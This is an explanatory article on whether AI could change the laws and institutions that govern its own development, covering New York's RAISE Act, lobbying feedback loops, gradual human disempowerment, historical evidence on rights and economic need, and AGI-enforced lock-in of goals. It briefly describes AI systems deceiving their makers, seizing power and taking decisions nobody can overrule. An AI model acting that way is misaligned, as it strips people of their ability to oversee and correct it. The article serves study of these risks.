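# Whether AI could change the institutions that shape its own development

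## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work ordinarily requiring human thought, such as writing, programming, recognising faces and planning. A handful of companies build the most capable systems, and many other bodies influence how they do it. Legislatures set conditions for releasing the systems, investors and customers pay for them, and regulators decide who may buy the chips that run them. These are institutions, meaning lasting sets of rules, organisations or norms that guide behaviour. AI may change them in ways that affect its own later development, and some of those changes may be hard to reverse.

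New York State's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, shows how this could happen. The state legislature passed it in June 2025 to govern developers of "frontier" models, the most advanced AI systems. The law firm Cooley compares the original and amended versions in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The original Act prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it required an independent audit every year. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It contains neither rule, and instead requires developers to publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

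Between the two versions, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums) called Leading the Future spent three months trying to steer the Act, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Its backers, who included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given it more than $100 million. So people enriched by AI, and by the expectation of profit from it, used some of that wealth to try to influence a law that will soon affect what AI developers may release.

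Each link in this loop is weaker than it looks. The super PAC's money came from investors and executives, and it is hard to say how much of it came from AI earnings. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that industry pressure preceded the changes. But Hochul also wanted a common benchmark with California. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), she first proposed California's text almost word for word, with 15 days to report a serious safety incident. Legislators got that down to 72 hours and secured a new state office with wider authority than California's law provides.

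### Two directions of influence

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, described both halves of such a loop in general terms. Analysts at the time mostly divided the dangers of AI into accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, where a person uses it to do harm. Both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a "structural perspective" on the environment and incentives around the people involved, because AI will "both shape and be shaped by" that environment. They compared the problem to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope may matter more than what triggered it.

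Their approach raises two questions. The first is how AI affects environments and incentives. For instance, it might give large firms a growing advantage over small ones and so produce monopolies, even if nobody misused it and no system failed. The second is how existing environments affect decisions about AI. Their example is the crash in early 2018 in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. Better sensors would not have removed the pressures behind that decision. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

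*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out that the structural perspective is a way of looking at risks, not a separate class of them. The Uber crash, for example, was an accident with structural causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not argue that the two influences form a self-reinforcing loop, but feedback loops have since become a more explicit subject, according to *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026). In the study of technology, the broader idea that technologies and social arrangements continuously shape each other is called co-production. Its usual rival is technological determinism, the family of views that technology develops largely by its own logic and drives social change.

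### Four claims

People who say that AI will "change society and thereby itself" may mean any of four things, and each takes more evidence than the one before:

1. AI changes institutions.
2. Those changes alter AI's later development.
3. The loop is reinforcing, so that the altered development changes institutions further in the same direction.
4. The result is very hard to undo.

The New York case gives some support to the claim that AI changes institutions. It is unknown whether the amended Act will alter AI's development, because it has not yet taken effect. Even once it does, the missing ban will matter only if a developer releases a model that the ban would have stopped. Institutions certainly can alter AI's development. According to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), the US government moved in June 2026 to halt the launch of Anthropic's Fable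 model over cybersecurity concerns, and rules on releasing models then became a main subject of the industry's lobbying. Showing that the loop is reinforcing would require evidence that the looser law brought the industry more money or influence, and that this loosened the law further. The case is also poor evidence that such changes are hard to undo, because the legislature rewrote the law within a year.

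Reinforcement and permanence can also occur separately. A constitutional clause may be very hard to remove even though no feedback loop sustains it, while a speculative boom reinforces itself for a while and then collapses.

"Development" covers how fast developers build and release systems, which abilities they pursue or neglect, who owns the systems and the chips behind them, and what goals and limits developers give the systems. One law can affect several of these. The ban in the original RAISE Act could have slowed releases, and the safety frameworks in the amended Act concern limits. The choice of which companies to cover matters for ownership. The legislature's version used computing cost, while the final version uses revenue above $500 million, which exempts a well-funded company that has sold little.

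AI companies also want different rules. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants regulation solely at the federal level, while Anthropic calls for stricter rules and supports state laws, and that each company has links to its own network of campaign spending. Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill. Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes at length Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said the aim was to let the Commerce Department ask a court to block models with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. Zvi thought the draft was too weak and objected to its limits on state law. If a company used its income to obtain rules that slowed its own releases, the loop would exist, but it would work against the growth that produced the income.

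### Tools and decision-makers

In New York, people made every decision, from the first donation to the governor's signature. AI was a tool in the broad sense that people used it, or money they made from it, to change an institution. AI systems might also make the decisions themselves, for example by setting an agency's priorities or choosing how to train the next AI system. A rough test of whether people are still deciding is whether a person has to agree before a decision takes effect and could realistically refuse. The boundary is blurred, because an official whose agreement is required may approve every recommendation for lack of time to read them.

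If people use AI as a tool to change the institutions that shape its development, the outcome depends mainly on who controls the AI and what they want. If AI systems make the decisions themselves, the outcome also depends on what goals the systems have and whether anyone can overrule them.

Competition may lead people to let AI systems make decisions even if nobody wants that outcome. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* describes scenarios in which competent, well-meaning people gradually hand control to AI systems because that is the only way to stay competitive economically and militarily. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a US defence policymaker, who expected his country to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". The issue has since reached civilian legislation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*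 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a proposed revision of a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would add disclosure and audit requirements for cases where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

### Feedback in numbers

In reinforcing feedback, a change causes further change in the same direction, while in balancing feedback it provokes a response that reduces the change. US policy on chip exports has shown signs of both. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the government agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By November 2026, Lau and colleagues report, members of both parties were pressing for stricter controls. That push was only partly a reaction to the policy, because a scandal around the chief executive had also fuelled it.

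A small calculation shows how much depends on the strength of a loop. Its numbers are an illustration and describe no real institution. Suppose something changes by 1 unit, and a fraction *g* of any change returns after one trip round the loop. This fraction is the loop gain, positive for reinforcing feedback and negative for balancing feedback. The first change of 1 returns as *g*, that returns as *g*², and so on:

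total = 1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + …

In the series 1 + *g* + *g*² + …, the terms after the first add up to *g* times the whole series. If the series converges to a total *T*, then *T* = 1 + *gT*, so *T* = 1/(1 − *g*). It converges only when *g* is between −1 and 1.

| Loop gain | Total after one return | Total after ten returns | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
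| 0.9 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 18.5 | never settles |

A reinforcing loop therefore doesn't always grow without limit. With a gain of 0.5, the total effect levels off at twice the original change. With a gain of 1.1, each return is larger than the last, and the total grows until something outside the calculation, such as a shortage of money or a revolt by voters, lowers the gain. When the gain is close to 1, a small error in estimating it can greatly change the result. If the estimate is 0.9 and could be off by 0.1 either way, the final effect might be five times the original change or it might have no limit. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) finds such a threshold in a mathematical model where AI systems retrain on content that spreads among people. Distortions in the model grow explosively once the feedback is strong enough. This finding is about the model's equations, and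 nobody has measured such a gain in a real society.

For institutions, there may be no single gain to measure, because the change takes a different form at each step, from dollars to clauses in a statute to features of a product, and these share no common unit. Even the dollars are hard to measure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to a watchdog group's count in POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). The companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million, and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to different accounting methods.

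Cause and effect also run both ways. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that the companies are spending so much because the public is demanding regulation. If he is right, the spending is partly a response to pressure as well as a source of it. The gain presumably also varies with the size of the push. A lot of lobbying, for example, may provoke a backlash when a little would go unnoticed. One can still look for the direction of each link, roughly estimate its strength, and watch for signs that the response is growing or fading.

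### Path dependence and two kinds of lock-in

In a path-dependent process, later outcomes depend on the order of earlier events, not only on present conditions. US law on AI may be an example. Congress could pass a law that overrides, or "preempts", state laws on AI, but the states are meanwhile passing their own, and these differ. "The longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption," the lawyer Andy Jung said in May 2026, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). The same federal bill might meet little resistance in one year and much more a few years later, once state rules are established.

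Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, complained that social scientists use the term "path dependence" loosely. *Modeling, Measuring, and Distinguishing Path Dependence, Outcome Dependence, and Outcome Independence* uses it only for processes in which early conditions continue to matter, and separates these from processes in which only recent history matters. If this year's AI law depends on last year's election, that alone does not show that choices made in 2025 will still matter in 2050.

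Writers often explain path dependence by increasing returns, where an option becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Pierson (2000) argued in *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics* that such processes are likely to be common in politics. The best-known version in economics is W. Brian Arthur's model of competing technologies. But increasing returns can occur without path dependence, if one option is so much better that everybody reaches it whatever the order of events.

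"Lock-in" has two senses. Technological lock-in means that leaving an established technology or arrangement is costly but possible, as when an office has stored all its records in one supplier's software. Permanent lock-in means that some feature of the world is very likely to last for an extremely long time, which *Here Are The Pathways* puts at centuries, millennia or longer. *What is lock-in* uses supplier lock-in and path dependence as models for the long-term kind. They are a reasonable source of ideas, but evidence that an arrangement is costly to leave does not show that it will last for millennia.

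Some illustrative arithmetic shows roughly how far apart they are. An arrangement with a 1% chance of ending in any given year would seem thoroughly stuck to the people living under it. It would have about a 37% chance of lasting a century, but only about a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. For a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, the yearly risk would have to be about one in ten thousand and stay that low through every war, invention and change of rulers.

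Anyone arguing that lock-in could be permanent therefore has to name something that would remove the usual ways of escaping it. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes several candidates, including a global concentration of power and institutions enforced by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. In the longer essay, Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill thinks such events are likely enough to be worth working on now, though he is not confident they will happen.

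## The view that institutions drift when they need people less

People could lose control of their institutions without anyone trying to take it from them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people in many small steps and humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. Each replacement may make sense to whoever decides on it, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that together the replacements could make the loss of influence effectively irreversible, which would be a case of permanent lock-in.

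A more familiar fear is that AI systems will deceive their makers and seize power. Researchers try to prevent this through "alignment", which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Gradual disempowerment is supposed to be possible even if alignment succeeds, because a company's AI could do what the company intends while the economy as a whole met people's needs less and less.

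### The six claims

The argument has six steps, which 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* summarises roughly as follows:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments broadly serve human interests.
2. Several things keep them doing so, including votes, consumer demand and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
3. Systems that rely less on people and more on AI will serve human interests less well.
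4. AI may win important roles partly because it pursues its instructions more ruthlessly than people do, and this could widen the gap further.
5. When one system stops serving people, others become more likely to follow. Powerful businesses, for example, have often influenced governments.
6. People could therefore lose influence little by little, perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case die out.

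The opening claim is only that institutions help people on balance. Economies have produced pollution and governments have fought wars, but populations have also grown, become richer and lived longer. Most of the dispute is about the third claim, which assumes that institutions treat people well largely because they need people, and that votes and purchases would not be enough without that need.

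This drift would also be hard to notice early. In one scenario from 80,000 Hours, a financial firm adopts AI traders that outperform its human ones, and competitors copy it. Politicians use AI advisers to win elections. The firms and politicians all see this as success. Later, a corporate board overrules its AI's advice, and the share price plunges because the AI had the better strategy. The directors still have the legal right to overrule the AI, but doing so has become expensive.

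Economists have a standard objection to the idea that people would run out of work. Even if machines were better at everything, people could still specialise in whatever they did least badly, and somebody would gain by hiring them at some wage. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, accepted the principle in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, but said the trouble of employing people might exceed the value of their work. He pointed out that employers don't hire 12-year-olds, even at a dollar an hour. He also expects that once machines are safer than human surgeons, a hospital that lets a human operate will look irresponsible.

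### Influence by choice and influence by being needed

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit from implicit influence. Explicit influence works through channels that exist for expressing preferences, chiefly voting and choosing what to buy. Implicit influence comes from institutions' need for people to take part, and people can have it without organising or even intending to influence anything. A government that relies on income tax gains when its people are healthy and educated enough to earn. A company that treats its engineers badly may lose them to a competitor.

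Soldiers have this kind of influence too. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that a general who announces a coup on the radio must still persuade commanders and troops to go along, and that anyone who knows a few soldiers can call them to find out who is in charge. With a robot army, a few people holding the administrator's password might be able to carry out a coup without the cooperation of thousands of others, even under the same constitution.

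Explicit and implicit influence support each other. A government that ignored an election result would risk strikes, unpaid taxes and mutiny. If AI did the work and guarded the ministries, and its owners paid the taxes, elections could still take place, but a government that lost one would risk less by staying in power. Duvenaud thinks that people's direct control over governments is already weak, and that Western states have treated their populations well for two or three centuries because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth.

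Culture is the least developed part of the theory. Culture has always depended on people to pass it on, so groups whose ideas ruined them tended to shrink or adopt other ideas. Duvenaud's extreme example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he describes as opposed to both violence and sex. AI systems could pass ideas to one another without this limit, so ideas that harmed people might still spread.

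### A chain through the economy, the state and culture

For example, if an insurance company replaced most of its claims staff with an AI system, money that used to go to wages would go to shareholders and to the company that supplies the AI. In a loose sense the AI would have earned this money, but the money would legally belong to the owners.

The supplier spends some of this money on lobbying and on campaigns about the benefits of automation. The treasury now collects less from wages and more from AI companies, so ministers have their own reason to please those companies. People also get more of their news and advice from AI systems, whose makers influence how the systems discuss automation. Legislators eventually drop a rule that a person must review every refused claim. That makes the AI cheaper to use, so other insurers replace their staff with it, and the supplier has more to spend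 on the next campaign.

The New York campaign is an example of the lobbying step, but not of the feedback step, in which a changed law speeds up the replacement of people.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical online post to which Kulveit and other co-authors replied, argues that the chain would break at culture. It accepts that AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but says that people with money would still decide what to pay for, and that those who chose things that helped them flourish would prosper and attract imitators. Kulveit answered that this treats preferences as coming from outside culture, when culture largely creates them. His example was anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan that influence right-wing discussion in the United States. The people behind them have little money, but he thinks they affect what even Elon Musk believes. The example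 shows that people with little money can influence the rich, but it is a weaker guide to AI, since people or companies would presumably own the systems producing the content.

The post also raises a more general objection. The economy, culture and the state affect one another, and people begin with influence over all three, so each could help to repair the others. For example, voters who lost their jobs could elect a government that taxed AI companies, which would be balancing feedback. One co-author replied that the links could just as easily work the other way, with people coming to believe that handing power to AI quickly is good. Both are possible in theory, and the outcome depends on whether people repair a loss of influence in one area before that loss weakens their ability to do so.

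### Rule by a few, or by nobody

Carvalho, an Oxford economist, argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) that a similar loss of mutual dependence could leave a small human elite in charge. He presents this as a "tail risk", an unlikely outcome bad enough to deserve attention, and describes three mechanisms behind it, which he calls amplifiers.

One account concerns economic concentration. Governments want growth and fear falling behind other countries, so they give AI companies a separate and more favourable set of laws. The companies use this advantage to buy businesses in energy, logistics and other sectors. Because AI matters to national security, the companies then become partners of the state. Eventually they can punish a country or a firm by cutting off its access to AI, much as workers punish an employer by going on strike. In this account, AI changes the law in ways that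 speed up its own development.

Another amplifier is the weakening of democracy. Owners have always needed workers, and states have needed large populations for production and war. Once AI and robots can meet these needs, Carvalho argues, elites have a reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a basic income for people without jobs. The remaining amplifier is a fall in human ability. People who expect AI to outcompete them may stop investing in skills, which would make them easier to replace.

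Extreme concentration requires the leading AI companies to keep a large advantage over their competitors, but Carvalho thinks the other two mechanisms could operate even if AI were cheap and widely available. He argues that industrialisation did not end this way because governments responded to the threat of revolution with universal suffrage and the welfare state. His proposed reforms include choosing some legislators by lot and a competition policy that addresses economic control as well as consumer prices, its usual concern.

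In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" risks, where a very capable AI system causes a sudden catastrophe, with "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative scenario, manipulation, surveillance, insecurity, economic disruption and declining trust each do limited damage but make one another worse. Society becomes less able to absorb shocks, until it collapses after an event it would once have survived. This could happen even if AI doesn't replace most workers, because a country with nearly full employment could still lose the trusted news sources and working courts it would need in a crisis.

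*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds it plausible that most people would lose power but doubts that everyone would. If AI systems do as they are told, presidents and company heads could ask them for honest warnings and then cooperate to stay in control, since there would be few enough leaders to negotiate. Kulveit thinks this overestimates leaders' control over large organisations, because the person nominally in charge is often closer to a servant of the institution. British officials still collect revenue in the king's name, for instance, but he has almost no say in how much they collect or where it goes.

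A commenter objected that English kings did not lose power imperceptibly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I after a civil war, and James II lost his throne when he defied Parliament. Later monarchs gave way peacefully partly because they knew what had happened to those two. This is a good objection to using the monarchy as a precedent for unnoticed decline, though the example still shows that a formal title can long outlast the power that once went with it.

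### What oil states show

States funded mainly by oil offer a partial test of whether governments serve their people because they need them. Oil brings in a lot of money and requires few workers, so a government that controls it depends less on taxing its population.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), by the political scientist Michael Ross, examined data from 113 countries for 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income and region. Ross suggested three reasons and found some support for each. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and spending high, which reduces demands for representation. They can also pay for larger security forces. Finally, oil wealth may not move people into the industrial and professional jobs that help them organise.

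Haber and Menaldo reached a contrary result in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed individual countries over time, using data going back to the nineteenth century, because comparing countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark cannot separate the effect of oil from differences that long predated it. Countries did not generally become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and some results pointed slightly the other way.

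Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that looking at the long period as a whole obscures a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil, but many governments then nationalised their industries. Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, Andersen and Ross found that oil did hinder moves to democracy after that change. If they are right, the effect depends on who receives the income, which supports Carvalho's concern with ownership. Because researchers disagree about how strong the effect is and when it applies, the oil evidence is not enough to support the whole premise.

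Norway is the usual exception. It had universal suffrage by 1913, more than half a century before companies found large oil fields off its coast in 1969. The state took a large share of the profits and put them in a public fund, and successive governments have mostly limited what they spend from it to its expected returns. Established democratic institutions can evidently survive a large income that owes little to most people's work. But Norwegians kept working and paying taxes, so their government still needed them, and their case doesn't show what would happen if almost nobody had a job.

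The Gulf monarchies show that a state can need people without giving them a say, and can look after people it hardly needs, although the theory tends to link need, political power and welfare. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, migrants do most of the work and the economy could not run without them, but they have no vote. The economy depends far less on citizens' labour, yet citizens receive generous benefits. They too have little power to remove their rulers, and their position is perhaps the closest existing model of comfortable disempowerment.

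### Armies, revolts and the vote

The history of voting rights provides better evidence for the premise, though people's ability to cause trouble mattered more there than their usefulness. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that nineteenth-century elites gave poorer men the vote to prevent revolution. They argue that elites did not simply hand out money because everybody knew a government could cancel the payments once the threat had passed. The vote was more convincing because it gave poorer people a say over future payments.

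*Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) tests whether unrest helped extend the vote in Britain. English farm labourers rioted in 1830 and 1831, between two parliamentary elections. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 constituencies and found that nearby riots raised support for politicians who favoured extending the vote. Parliament extended it in the Great Reform Act of 1832. The labourers had almost no votes, so their influence came from the threat of more riots.

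Ferejohn and Rosenbluth argue in *Forged Through Fire* (2016) that rulers also conceded political rights when they needed large numbers of ordinary people to fight. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was conscripting men of that age for the Vietnam War. But the link is far from universal. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers, and Swiss women could not vote in federal elections until 1971, although the economy had always relied on their work.

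Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage studied thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014). Railways made huge armies practical in the nineteenth century, and precise long-range weapons made them less useful in the late twentieth. The United States stopped conscripting in 1973 but did not take the vote away from young men, and other democracies that shrank their armies also kept universal suffrage. This counts against any simple version of the theory in which rights disappear soon after the need that produced them. A defender of the theory can reply that the same people were still needed as workers and taxpayers, and that AI might end the need for people in all of these roles within a few decades.

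Slavery is a further difficulty for this view. The cotton economy of the American South depended completely on enslaved people, but this gave them no political rights. Owners used force to prevent them from leaving or refusing to work. Being needed gives people influence only when they can withhold what others need from them. This narrows the theory, but it also means that influence could decline before AI replaces anyone, because a credible threat of replacement might be enough to weaken a strike.

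### Pensioners and other people whom the economy does not need

Pensioners are a more encouraging case. Most have stopped working, so they can't gain leverage by threatening to strike. Yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them and rarely dare to cut their pensions.

In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Campbell traces how this happened in the United States. Older Americans used to take relatively little part in politics. Social Security, the public pension system, gave them enough income and free time to participate, and a shared benefit to defend. They became some of the country's most active citizens, and they protested effectively when politicians proposed cuts. This reinforcing feedback gave more influence to people who no longer worked, which is the opposite of what a theory based only on economic need would predict.

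But pensioners have advantages that a permanently unemployed population might lack. Many paid for their pensions through decades of work, so their claim to them is widely accepted. Their children have jobs and would resent having to support them if pensions were cut. Younger voters expect to draw pensions themselves one day. Above all, there are plenty of workers to tax. Children and people with severe disabilities also have legal protections without economic leverage, but they too live in societies where most adults work, and where relatives and campaigners can speak up for them.

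One of Kulveit's co-authors uses pensioners to make the opposite point in the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Someone who loses their savings but can work will probably recover, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. The co-author also thinks older people's influence mostly fades well before they die, as they leave their jobs and lose touch with the people who run things. Campbell's findings suggest otherwise, at least in voting. The co-author is surely right about the risk of losing everything at once, which anybody whose whole income depended on a decision by the state would also face.

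### Labour's share of income

If economies were coming to need people less, one might expect workers to receive a smaller share of national income, as they now do in the United States. Employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*. The share peaked at about 58% in 1970, and 2026 is on course to be the first year since 1929 with a share below half.

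Other measures give quite different levels. Popular Information (2026) reports the share that the Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates for businesses outside farming. In *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, DiSalvo and York (2026) prefer to leave out both taxes collected before income reaches households and depreciation, the cost of replacing worn-out buildings and equipment.

| Measure | Recent figure | Earlier figure | Source |
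|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay and benefits, as a share of gross domestic income | 49.6% (third quarter of 2026) | about 58% (1970) | Hindustan Times |
| Labour's share in businesses outside farming | 52.8% (second quarter of 2026) | 63.9% (first quarter of 2000) | Popular Information |
| Employees' pay and benefits, as a share of net income | 68.3% (second quarter of 2026) | about 75% (1970s) | DiSalvo and York |

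Kulveit and colleagues use a figure of about 60% of gross domestic product (GDP). Their figure is higher than the 49.6% mainly because it comes from the Penn World Table, an international database whose compilers add an estimate of what self-employed people earn by working. The 49.6% covers only employees, so it leaves out what a plumber who owns the business earns by working. The 49.6% is also a share of gross domestic income rather than GDP, but the two measure the same economy in different ways and are usually close.

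Self-employment explains only part of the gap. DiSalvo and York calculate that in the second quarter of 2026, employees received 50.4 cents of every dollar of gross income, while owners of unincorporated businesses received 6.7 cents. Even if all of the owners' income counted as pay for work, the total would be about 57%. The 60% figure also describes an earlier year, when employees received more. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that labour has lost ten percentage points since the paper came out.

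Only part of the other half of the economy goes to investors. Depreciation took nearly 17 cents of each dollar, and taxes on production and imports took another 7. DiSalvo and York of the Tax Foundation, a tax-policy think tank, put capital's share of net income at between 22.6% and 31.7%, depending on how one treats business owners' income. They also point out that labour's share of net income is now close to its late-1940s level of about 69%. Still, that share has fallen substantially, from 75% to 68.3%, so their method changes the size and history of the decline more than its recent direction.

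AI cannot have caused most of the decline in workers' share of GDP, which began in the 1970s and sped up in the 2000s. By DiSalvo and York's measure, the largest jump in capital's share since 2000 came in 2020 and 2021, before the current AI tools were available. McGeever (2026), in *Can productivity boom lift US workers' record low share of GDP?*, gives the usual explanations, which are weaker bargaining power, globalisation and earlier technology.

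The last few years are less clear. Scheid (2026) attributes the recent fall at least partly to companies' adoption of AI, while Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) treats AI only as a possible cause. AI could also lower the share in more than one way. Companies might replace staff, as the theory predicts, or chipmakers might earn such enormous profits from the investment boom that total income rises faster than wages, even if nobody loses a job. Before-tax domestic profits reached a record 13.2% of domestic income in the third quarter, compared with an average of 9% in the year before the pandemic, but that increase is consistent with either explanation.

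Labour's share is an imperfect measure of need, because employers can depend heavily on people who have no union and few alternatives. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) quotes Elise Gould, an economist at the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, as saying that workers "just don't have leverage to bid up their wages". Politics may also limit the decline. Jason Draho of the bank UBS told Hindustan Times that a political backlash would begin if the share fell much further, and the newspaper lists wages that lag behind prices among the causes of the Democrats' victories in the November elections.

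### Taxing AI before the leverage is gone

The most practical objection to the theory is that voters could act while they still have influence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that people own the machines, and that even if AI systems somehow earned wages, a government could tax those wages at more than 50% and hand out the proceeds. It also predicts that the problem will develop slowly enough for people to understand it and respond.

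A simple example supports the objection. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income and workers receive 50. AI then doubles production to 200 but cuts total wages to 10, leaving 190 for owners. An extra tax of about 21% on the owners' income would replace the 40 units workers lost, and a tax of about 47% would give workers half of the doubled economy. These sums ignore existing taxes and any effect on investment, but if AI makes a country much richer, finding the money should not be the main difficulty.

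Kulveit questions who would keep collecting the tax, since taxes and property rights both depend on a state willing to enforce them. When people live on wages, a hostile or incompetent government can make them poorer, but they can still sell their labor. If they live on redistributed AI income, their whole livelihood depends on the government continuing to pay. Redistribution would therefore make people more dependent on a state that was coming to need them less.

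Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that if a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) were people's only income, they could get ahead only by campaigning for a larger payment, and many would become something like full-time activists. Governments would then face constant pressure from people who contributed nothing to production, and would have a reason to reduce those people's power. But Duvenaud also said it was plausible that humans would keep a lasting share of the income, and that he had no "slam-dunk story" for how they would lose it.

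One way to reduce the dependence is to give people assets. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests using AI taxes to give everyone a sum of money, requiring them by law to invest it, and letting them spend only the returns. After the initial transfer, people would have an income that didn't depend on annual budgets. This partly answers Kulveit's reply, since confiscating property from the whole population is harder than trimming a benefit. But courts would still have to protect the shares, and owners would have to get a fair part of new wealth as well as old. Duvenaud cites the English aristocracy as a warning, since they owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new fortunes.

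Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the franchise supports both sides. A payment granted under temporary pressure is easy to cancel, as Kulveit fears. But the vote was valuable because it outlasted the threat that produced it, and people have used temporary leverage before to win lasting rights. Duvenaud sees a race between two trends. People still have a great deal of influence but coordinate badly, and AI may help them coordinate while reducing their influence. A transfer of assets would be much easier to win while most voters still had jobs they could refuse to do.

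## The view that AI makes deliberate entrenchment possible

Gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone wanting it, but AI might also help people who want to fix some feature of the world in place permanently, whether they are a dictator's circle, a religious movement or a democratic majority. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten tried to do this by suppressing the worship of gods other than Aten, the sun disc, and giving monuments names like "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After he died, Egyptians gradually returned to their old religion, and many of the monuments came down. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) suggests that he would perhaps have prevented this if he could, and argues that AGI would make it possible to prevent such reversals.

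They claim that once AGI exists, people could build an institution that pursued almost any goal they chose for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They assume that AGI would work at least as well and as cheaply as people, but not that it would be far more intelligent, and they accept that the necessary techniques might take longer to develop than AGI. The institution would have to preserve a detailed statement of its goals, use AI systems that faithfully pursued them, and prevent anyone or anything from disrupting it.

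### Preserving the goals

A written text is a poor record of what its writers wanted. The people who wrote the Bible have influenced today's world more than anyone who lived before writing, but nobody can find out what they would have thought about a new technology. Finnveden and colleagues argue that with AGI, founders could store a mind as well as a text, such as a computer emulation of a human brain or an AI system that had discussed difficult cases with them at length. Later generations could then ask it new questions. The founders' goals might be to keep making decisions democratically, to ban certain weapons, to revere a particular religion, or to do whatever some group of people would have wanted.

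A stored mind is a very long string of digits, and hardware faults occasionally change digits. The basic remedy is to keep several copies and go by the majority. Suppose an institution keeps three copies, each copy has a probability *p* = 0.01 of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent. The majority fails if exactly two copies fail, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

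3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³ ≈ 0.0003

Three copies therefore cut the yearly risk by a factor of more than thirty. If the institution replaces failed copies at the end of each year, the same calculation gives these results for larger numbers:

| Copies | Chance that a majority fails in one year | Chance of this at least once in a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | almost certain |
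| 3 | about 1 in 3,400 | almost certain |
| 7 | about 1 in 3 million | 29% |
| 11 | about 1 in 2.3 billion | 0.04% |

Keeping eleven copies takes few resources, and error-correcting codes work better than plain copying. A computer can protect calculations in a similar way by doing each part several times on different hardware and passing on the most common answer.

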